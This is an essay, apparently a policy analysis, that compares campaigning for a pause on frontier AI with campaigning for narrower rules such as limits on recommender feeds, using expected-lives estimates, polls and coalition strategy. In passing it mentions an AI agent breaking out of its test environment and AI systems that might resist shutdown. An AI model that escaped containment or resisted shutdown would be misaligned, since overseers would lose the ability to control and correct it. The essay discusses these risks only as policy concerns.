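The last row makes the biggest difference. If better feeds led to better decisions about AI, and so lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the year's work on the rule would gain another 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 80,000 lives. That is twice the gain from the pause, not counting the benefit to the people who use the feeds. Because the work is 100 times as likely to secure the rule, the rule would match the pause with only a hundredth of its effect on the risk, or 0.05 percentage points. The evidence for any such effect is thin, so an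 advocate who includes it makes the result depend on the input with the least support.

Rules for frontier developers could more plausibly have an effect of that size, since they act on the danger directly. If the same year's work made a strict testing law one percentage point more likely, the law would need to cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9.95 per cent to match the pause.

Some inputs are also linked. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should use a small T, which favours the pause, but should also doubt that a pause will come in time. If T is 3 and the pause has a 50% chance of coming in time, the rule matches the pause when feeds do harm equivalent to losing 6.7 million lives a year.

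### The benefits a pause would delay

A pause might also delay cures and other benefits. These losses would occur only if a pause happened, so they are subtracted from the 400 million lives that a successful pause saves on average. They would cancel the gain only if they reached 400 million lives.

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. If it prevented all of them as soon as it arrived, a pause that delayed it by about six and a half years would lose as many lives as it saved. If it prevented half, the break-even delay would be 13 years. A pause of two or three years would therefore save far more lives than it lost. One that lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues think theirs might, would lose more than it saved unless it lowered the risk by far more than five percentage points or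 superintelligence prevented a much smaller share of deaths.

Bostrom's own models justify less delay than the example does. They assume that 1 person in 40 dies each year until superintelligence arrives, which would be 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the real number. At that rate, the gain in the example would disappear after about two years. In his models, the best policy is usually to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system.

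The most quoted number in his paper comes from a simpler model. If people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, building it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. One critic called this a deal that kills 97 per cent of people to extend the lives of the rest. The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that most people would value their next 40 years more than a later 40. Bostrom adds some of this in his later models. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless counts the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

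Economists who weigh different benefits get very different limits on acceptable risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare accepts a one-off risk of extinction from transformative AI only if it is below 0.28 per cent. Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent is about 350 times higher, so an advocate can't treat either number as the standard view of how much risk the benefits justify.

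### Which inputs have evidence behind them

World population is the only well-measured input in the example. The experiments on live feeds found such small effects that removing 10 per cent of the harm looks optimistic, at least for a new ranking. They provide no figure for limits on autoplay or notifications.

The estimate of the chance of catastrophe is based on opinion. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who work on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They chose this field partly because they were worried, so their answers are probably biased upwards. An advocate also has to check what outcome a percentage refers to. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues could count a million deaths as a catastrophe. If the example uses a million deaths instead of 8 billion, the year's work on a pause saves five lives.

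Estimates of how far a pause would reduce the risk depend on assumed hazards. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the modelled chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if countries race and 6.7 per cent if they comply with a mutual pause of 24 months. Those figures would raise the gain in the example to about 586,000 lives. If the takeoff, the period of very rapid progress, lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk with the same pause is 26.1 per cent. In the baseline, the last supportable date for reviewing the agreement is about month 19, before the pause ends.

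*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that whether a pause raises or lowers risk can depend on when it starts. In one version of its model, researchers learn nothing during a pause, but computing power keeps growing. The laboratory therefore gets through the later stages of development faster when it resumes and spends less time exposed to danger. A pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers the total risk, because the shorter exposure more than offsets the extra danger during the wait, while a later pause raises it. This result is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about an overhang, and it holds only if going faster isn't disproportionately dangerous.

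The remaining input, how much one year's campaigning raises the chance of a pause, is a guess. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate such effects, describes randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs instead. For a campaign, these might be things that can be counted, such as the number of legislators who change their position.

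### Published estimates for pause campaigns

The most specific published estimate is for a ban on superintelligence rather than a pause. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour think ControlAI would have about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban in the next few years with $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. They say they estimated the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling" and that the smaller budget could be anything from $30 million to $80 million.

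If the campaign took three years, it would cost $150 million, or $150,000 for each 0.01 points of probability. That is about what one well-paid employee costs for a year, so the example's main guess is about as optimistic as ControlAI's. If a ban also cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the campaign would save a life for every $3.75 it spent. With the larger budget, each additional life saved would cost about $17.

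The campaign given a 10 per cent chance of success would have to pass six barriers. For example, superintelligence would have to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries, and a ban would need the support of either the US and China or a coalition strong enough to deter anyone outside it. If the campaign had a 68 per cent chance of passing each barrier after passing the one before, its overall chance would be about 10 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 1.6 per cent. One of the three writers tried this calculation but relied on his intuition instead, because people can make such an estimate as low as they like by adding more barriers. A critic replied that the essay doesn't explain why the higher figure is 30 per cent rather than 3 or 0.3.

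More than 110 British lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign, including half of those it briefed. But the statement they signed asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a law requiring testing could satisfy, so their signatures are better evidence of demand for rules on frontier developers than for a ban.

The campaign would look cheap even at a much lower probability. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts the cost of saving a life through the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell at about $5,000. At that price, $150 million saves 30,000 lives. ControlAI would match this by raising the chance of a ban by 0.0075 percentage points, less than a thousandth of the increase it claims.

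That comparison leaves out the possibility of doing harm. Another critic of ControlAI's plan argued that warnings about AI had already helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that convincing governments of AI's power could start an arms race. The history of nuclear weapons supports both the critic and one of the writers, who answered that governments should be more cautious than a single entrepreneur because they spread decisions over many people.

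PauseAI's supporters make less precise claims. Da Rui and Fournes call funding its work one of the best-value contributions to reducing AI risk. In *Where I am donating in 2025*, a donor to PauseAI US says peaceful protests "probably help". With the example's other inputs, the roughly $600,000 PauseAI has spent since 2023 would be as cost-effective as donations to the GiveWell charities if it had raised the chance of a pause by 1 in 3.3 million, a change too small for anyone to detect.

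### Tiny probabilities and future generations

Many people distrust a calculation that can justify spending on such a small chance. Almost any campaign might have 1 chance in 3.3 million of preventing a disaster, and its opponents can claim that it is just as likely to cause one. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about fears that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, discusses an objection by the American judge Richard Posner. He suggested that as a risk of death shrinks, the amount people will pay to avoid it may shrink even faster, until they demand no compensation for bearing a minuscule risk. The article argues in response that a life doesn't become less valuable because the chance of losing it is small.

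That reply works when someone knows the probability. If a factory exposes 8 billion people to a risk of 1 in a million, about 8,000 of them will die, even though each person's risk is tiny. The reply works less well for a pause, where the probability is a guess and the whole world shares one outcome. A better answer is that the chances are small only because the example divides the work into small pieces. The risk itself is 10 per cent, much higher than the risk of fire that people insure against, and ControlAI puts the chance that its whole campaign succeeds at 10 per cent too.

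The case for spending on AI safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities either. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what people already pay to reduce ordinary risks of death, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. But this argument supports any method that reduces the risk, so a pause still has to be compared with the alternatives.

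Counting future generations makes work on a pause far more valuable. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses an estimate that 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the galaxy. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of doom, so preventing one saves 10³⁰ expected lives. The year's work on a pause prevents five microdooms. No harm from feeds to people alive today could be as large, and a delay of a few decades in curing disease would hardly matter by comparison.

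The pause still wouldn't automatically come out ahead, because the number of future people also multiplies any effect the recommender rule has on extinction. The rule would again match the pause if it lowered the risk by 0.05 points. An advocate who counts future generations can therefore ignore h and T, but needs a much firmer opinion on whether better feeds or stricter testing make extinction less likely.

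With stakes this large, the objection to tiny probabilities is also much harder to answer. A campaign with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of securing a pause would appear to save 500 trillion lives in expectation. An advocate who can't accept that could ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. The year's work in the example has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so it would pass. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and anyone could make a good campaign fail it by splitting the budget into enough small donations and judging each one separately.

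## Public support and whether to campaign for both

A campaign needs people who will write to a politician, sign a petition or come to a meeting, whatever a calculation of expected lives recommends. Most people in the United States and Britain tell pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI even if it then develops more slowly, but far fewer have acted on that view. Advocates therefore need to know which demand people would act on, as well as which they agree with.

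### What people tell pollsters

Two American polls from around September 2026 asked about slowing or stopping AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the first, an online poll of 1,277 adults by Reuters and Ipsos. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers the second, by Politico. Two other surveys asked about regulation, one by Gallup in October 2025 and one by King's College London, which ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes. Press accounts paraphrase most of the questions:

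| Poll | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if capabilities develop more slowly | 80% in favour |
| King's College London, UK | Close regulation of AI companies, even if that slows development | About two-thirds in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US | Whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico, US | Whether to pause more advanced models or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |

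Support is lower for the stricter measures. Differences in wording and samples may explain part of this, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 32-point gap between rules and a pause. A pause still has a 17-point lead, which is large for a policy that no government has adopted.

Those answers don't commit anybody to a particular law, since a respondent who favours a pause may be thinking of six months or thirty years. The reported questions also mention only one drawback, slower progress, and leave out the inspections, sanctions and limits on owning chips that an enforceable treaty would need. Support might fall once opponents advertised those drawbacks. None of the four questions concerned recommender systems, so the polls can't show whether voters would put a pause ahead of a feed law.

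Many people probably don't see the two demands as alternatives. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat quoted in Common Dreams, wants to "pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing, to prevent grave harm. A voter who agrees with him could answer yes to every question in the table.

Politicians also risk little by ignoring public agreement if voters care more about something else. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the subject extremely important. It estimates that AI risk would have to become one of a country's top two or three priorities before its government went as far as stopping a race to superintelligence. Political scientists who examined nearly 1,800 policy questions in the United States found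 that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while those of organised groups and wealthy people had much more.

Public concern can also fall. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that the share worried about losing control of AI had dropped from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The survey probably came before the attack on Hugging Face became widely known, and the American polls since then suggest that concern is rising. Advocates planning a three-year campaign can't assume that today's majority support will last.

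### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which of AI's harms move people to act. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result, and reported its findings in March 2026. The lab explains in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* that it tested 11 arguments, on subjects such as environmental damage, job losses, algorithmic bias, surveillance and human extinction.

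The lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about a harm, and turned the results into an index in which the strongest argument scores 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The index is useful for comparing arguments, but a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act on the risk of extinction.

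Job loss is the harm people mention most often when nobody prompts them, so a campaigner who relied on an ordinary poll might well have led with it. The trial suggests that this would have been a mistake, at least in Britain. The emotion most closely associated with action was anger rather than fear or anxiety. (That is a correlation, and people who are inclined to protest may simply get angry more easily.)

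By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing takes only seconds for someone already answering questions about AI. A quarter of all British adults would be about 14 million people, whereas a well-publicised petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, passed half a million signatures. Because the study's petition asked for regulation, it doesn't show how many participants would have signed one for a pause.

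The middle of the ranking is less certain than the ends. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's request for funding, describes a split-sample design, in which each group reads a different argument. If the lab divided its participants evenly, about 315 people read each one. With a quarter of people signing, two such groups could easily differ by as much as seven percentage points by chance.

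The results of a trial like this also depend on how each message is written. If the passage on water use was well written and the passage on extinction was dull, part of the gap between them comes from the writing. The lab warned in its proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it. News also changes what people care about. The lab noticed far more anger about child safety in participants' comments during the peak week of the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok.

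The lab's funding is another reason to want a replication. Its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A finding that environmental arguments mobilise people best suits that donor well. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how far the funding could have influenced the analysis, but the funding could still have influenced which arguments the lab tested and how it wrote them.

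A similar study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk mobilised them least. But jobs and children came top, not the environment, so the two studies disagree about what should replace extinction as a message for the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction is a weak message because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and can't connect an abstract catastrophe with their own lives.

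Campaigners may be able to make a catastrophic risk moving by describing one person it harms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of several stories about AI, in which the most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports. However, a story that raises concern doesn't necessarily lead anyone to attend a meeting.

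None of this evidence settles which law advocates should ask for. Neither a pause nor a feed law is designed to address the harm that mobilised people most in the British trial. A pause would remove one reason for building data centres, but companies would still want many of them to run their existing models. Advocates can honestly use messages about children to support limits on addictive feeds, but those messages are a poor fit for a halt to frontier training.

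### A march in London and opposition to data centres

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI marched through central London with two other groups, Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise. It was PauseAI's largest protest so far, and the organisers considered it a major step forward. A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the turnout in the thousands and called the march the biggest ever protest about the use of AI. A photo caption in Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026), a copy of Social Change Lab's article, puts it in the hundreds, and another account gives about 300.

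Campaigns against data centres are much larger. Gallup found in 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly, compared with 53 per cent who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed data centres. A petition with just over 1,800 signatures ended a proposed project in one small Pennsylvania town. Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. ZNetwork reports that more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined a coalition against them. During 2025, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction.

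Sending an email takes much less effort than marching, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because people also fill town halls over data centres, and some meetings have had to move outdoors. A data centre has a fixed location and needs a planning permit, which officials who live nearby can refuse. Residents can object at the next public meeting, but no such meeting is held before a training run.

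Most of these residents are worried about water, electricity bills, noise and secretive planning, and a company can often satisfy them without changing its plans for AI. This may limit their support for a pause, though advocates might hope to recruit them because frontier training also needs data centres. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 to find out how Google meant to cool a new data centre and learned that it would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google later agreed to a smaller project that didn't use water for cooling, and it went ahead. The change helped people who needed the water but did little for anyone who wanted to keep the data centre from running at all.

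Two European cases suggest that public support helps a halt to last. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, Meta planned a data centre that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it in December 2021. Opponents then won a majority in local elections, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. The government imposed a moratorium on the largest data centres, Meta gave up in July 2022, and the Netherlands now restricts such facilities to two sites. In Ireland, the grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. No politician had voted for that halt, and it lapsed in December 2025. Ireland's government had supported the industry throughout, so the public's role isn't the only difference between the countries. The comparison still fits Karnofsky's worry about pauses that the next government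 can cancel.

Advocates can also influence a legislature without drawing crowds. ControlAI won over more than a hundred British lawmakers with private briefings about extinction, the least effective subject in the British trial. A briefing gives the speaker time to explain an unfamiliar argument to someone whose job includes thinking about national emergencies. The same message could therefore work in a minister's office even if it is wrong for a leaflet. Legislators convinced in private will still want to know whether their position would win them votes, which is roughly what Saskia Bricmont told PauseAI.

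### The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction

People who work on present harms have long objected to campaigns about extinction. Within days of the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that it focused on imagined future systems and did not address what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulation that enforces transparency instead of a pause.

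The objection returned that autumn, when the British government held a summit on the safety of frontier AI. Damini Satija of Amnesty International (2023) warned against being led by "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" at the expense of people whose rights AI already affects. In her view, the agenda favoured the technology industry's interests. Other organisations made the objection more mildly in the *Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. They asked governments to regulate the full range of risks, including software that sets workers' pay or decides who gets social benefits, and to begin by properly enforcing existing rules. Their position also allows for rules on frontier models.

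Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether headlines about AI causing extinction make the public care less about bias or fraud, which could happen if people have a limited capacity for worry. In three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Participants were also more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

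This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't crowd out concern about the other, at least in the short term. But Satija's complaint was about a summit's agenda. An experiment that measures worry after a few headlines can't show how a minister divides her time, what a newspaper puts on its front page or which organisations a foundation pays. Even if people can worry more about both dangers at once, a parliamentary session has a fixed number of days, and those spent on one danger aren't available for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't measure what participants would do about either kind of harm, or which they wanted a government to tackle first.

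In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed both SB 53, the frontier safety law, and SB 243, which regulates AI companion chatbots. This is some evidence that legislators can address a catastrophic risk and a present harm in the same year. One issue could still displace the other elsewhere, particularly in a national parliament that passes one large technology bill every few years, and even more so at a summit with two days of meetings.

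Campaigners should also consider that talk of extinction puts some people off. Some people worry a good deal about fraud, surveillance or chatbots for children but think the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong. Some of them also believe that warnings about all-powerful AI help companies advertise their products. They won't join a movement that is only about extinction, even if it draws little media coverage away from other issues. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* reports a similar view among activists, who want people to see how AI affects their material lives rather than think of it as an abstract technology.

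In *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described the organisations working on AI as few, concentrated in richer countries and divided between those that address immediate harms and those that prioritise extinction risk. By autumn 2026, some of the groups addressing immediate harms had begun to call for a pause on frontier AI, the main remedy sought by groups that prioritise extinction risk.

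### Two civil society statements

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 organisations and individual experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They work on subjects such as digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment, so many of them come from the part of civil society that had criticised the emphasis of the 2023 letter.

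Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed the call for a moratorium, reprints its text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories mention the warnings about extinction, but they base their argument mostly on harms they believe are already here, including mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of power. They want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding international agreement. They also ask companies to stop deploying these models and investors to stop funding them.

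The moratorium would end only after five conditions had been met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and each model has effective means of containment and shutdown.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and safety, along with serious incidents, identified risks and failed tests.
3. Companies identify and prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
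4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The first three conditions amount to targeted regulation of developers, and the fifth regulates particular uses. The signatories are in effect asking for a pause first, as a way to get the rules. Companies that can't sell anything until the rules exist would have a strong reason to stop lobbying against them. But a pause is harder to win than the rules, and this approach requires winning it first.

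The demand would stop the sale of frontier AI as well as its training, so it addresses present harms better than an ordinary pause would. It also goes much further than the statements AI companies and their employees made that summer. It would still leave small voice-cloning programs, police cameras and recommender systems in use. The definition of frontier AI is broad, covering advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm", which could include most of the leading products on sale.

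Three days later, 80 organisations and individuals endorsed a different letter, organised by a university centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative. The initiative brings together human rights groups, academics, investors and technology companies. According to APC's summary, *MAP-AI Open Letter*, the endorsers welcome the concerns of AI companies' leaders and employees but want these to reinforce, not displace, attention to harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years. Their examples include biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers and military uses of AI that break international law.

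They recommend several overlapping initiatives, based on human rights law and existing institutions, instead of a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. They argue that urgency does not justify excluding people from the drafting. They say new rules should be narrow and well justified, and governments should consult widely to prevent both capture by industry and abuse by the state. Their main recommendations do not include a halt to frontier AI.

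Both groups are concerned about present harms but favor different remedies, so that concern alone doesn't decide between a pause and narrower rules. They disagree largely about whether to trust governments with emergency powers. Supporters of the moratorium trust governments to use such powers well once the danger is plain, while the October endorsers worry about what governments do with them. Belrose shares that worry, though she was thinking of a far more powerful global authority.

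When initiatives overlap, one can fail without bringing down the others. Overlapping initiatives suit problems that countries can deal with separately, such as data workers' conditions or biased decisions about benefits. They would be a poor way to pause training, because a developer could move to whichever country had joined the fewest initiatives. Advocates could still support a narrow treaty on frontier training and leave everything else to several institutions. The October letter's endorsers object to a comprehensive treaty, but they might accept one limited to counting chips. Their preference for open, unhurried drafting would still be hard to reconcile with a halt next year.

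### The case for one coalition

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is an attempt to unite these groups. Its drafters included AI experts, artists, parents, workers and religious leaders, according to *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits*, a petition supporting it. Its five headings call for keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding AI companies responsible. The organisers hope for the largest public campaign on AI in history. Common Dreams reports on a Pro-Human Assembly that brought together Sanders and Bannon, who agree on very little else.

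Broad support is useful in a country where each party tends to reject whatever the other adopts. It also brings in people with different skills and contacts. A parents' organisation can get many people to write to a senator, a union can strike, and a technical group can explain to both what a safety test would have to measure.

Broad alliances are especially good at blocking proposals. In 2025 Congress considered freezing state AI laws, which would have threatened rules on both children's chatbots and frontier models. After a revolt in both parties, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Its opponents only had to agree that states should keep their powers, even if they disagreed about how states should use them. Later federal proposals to override state laws give the same groups a reason to stay in touch.

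Independent testing, incident reporting and access for researchers can help regulators deal with both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm herself and an agent that breaks out of its test environment. A coalition could win these measures by campaigning on the first problem, and regulators could then apply them to the second.

Britain's Online Safety Act shows how far a law can broaden in this way. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm, some of which Instagram's software had recommended to her. Her father campaigned for years, and a coroner later found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed a law covering a much wider range of harms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Ministers can add priority offences without passing another act. The law's age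 checks are easy to dodge and critics call it censorship, but Parliament debated repealing it and refused. Child safety has supporters in every party, which helps explain why the law has survived and grown despite its flaws.

This is probably the strongest example for anyone who wants to regulate recommender systems first, but it is weaker evidence that doing so leads to a pause. The law's extensions all concern harmful content and products in use, and none limits the training of a frontier model. The officials who enforce it have learned to examine feeds and age checks, but not to count chips or judge whether an AI system could resist shutdown.

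### The case against

A coalition can ask only for what its members accept. None of the five headings in the Pro-Human AI Declaration mentions a halt to training or a change to recommender systems, and a company that sells chatbots could endorse most of them without altering a product. Supporters can read "keep humans in charge" as a ban on superintelligence or as a right to speak to a person at the bank. That ambiguity helps to collect signatures, but it leaves a legislator free to choose the cheapest interpretation. (Elmore made the same complaint about the slogan "regulate AI".)

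Members of a coalition may also win at different times. If a feed law passes first, parents who joined to protect their children have what they wanted and may leave the coalition. Groups worried about extinction would then have spent several years helping with a measure that barely affects their problem. The order matters less to the parents, who lose little if a pause comes first, though they would wait longer for anything that changed how their children spend their evenings.

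Leading with present harms has another drawback for campaigners whose main worry is extinction, because they would have to recruit supporters with one concern and later ask them to act on another. Some would follow, as the data-centre campaigns may yet show, since people who distrust AI companies over water use are likely to be more receptive to other warnings about them. Others would feel misled, and companies would readily point out the difference between the campaign's public message and its organisers' private views. Campaign groups would also find it hard to keep their own staff interested, since people who joined to prevent extinction would be working on planning applications instead.

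The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that this concealment may be unnecessary. If people can worry about both dangers at once, a campaigner can start with fraud and chatbots, which most listeners already care about, and still explain that loss of control worries her most. Social Change Lab's result is a reason not to rely on extinction alone. But the lab tested each argument separately, so its result doesn't show that mentioning extinction after a more familiar harm would put people off.

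Groups can also cooperate without merging their demands. PauseAI US already lobbies the same congressional offices for both a treaty and a transparency bill, and PauseAI, a separate organisation, shared its London march with two other groups. A loose alliance could oppose federal attempts to override state laws and jointly ask for incident reporting, while each member kept its own campaign and definition of success. Journalists will ask why one speaker wants to stop frontier training and the next wants a chronological feed, but that is easier to explain than a joint demand that neither would have written.

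A small organisation still can't campaign equally for everything its allies want. It can sign a joint letter in an afternoon, but drafting a bill, finding sponsors and answering the industry's objections can take its five staff a year. If they divide that year between a chip treaty and a rule on autoplay in apps, they may not develop enough expertise in either for legislators to consult them.
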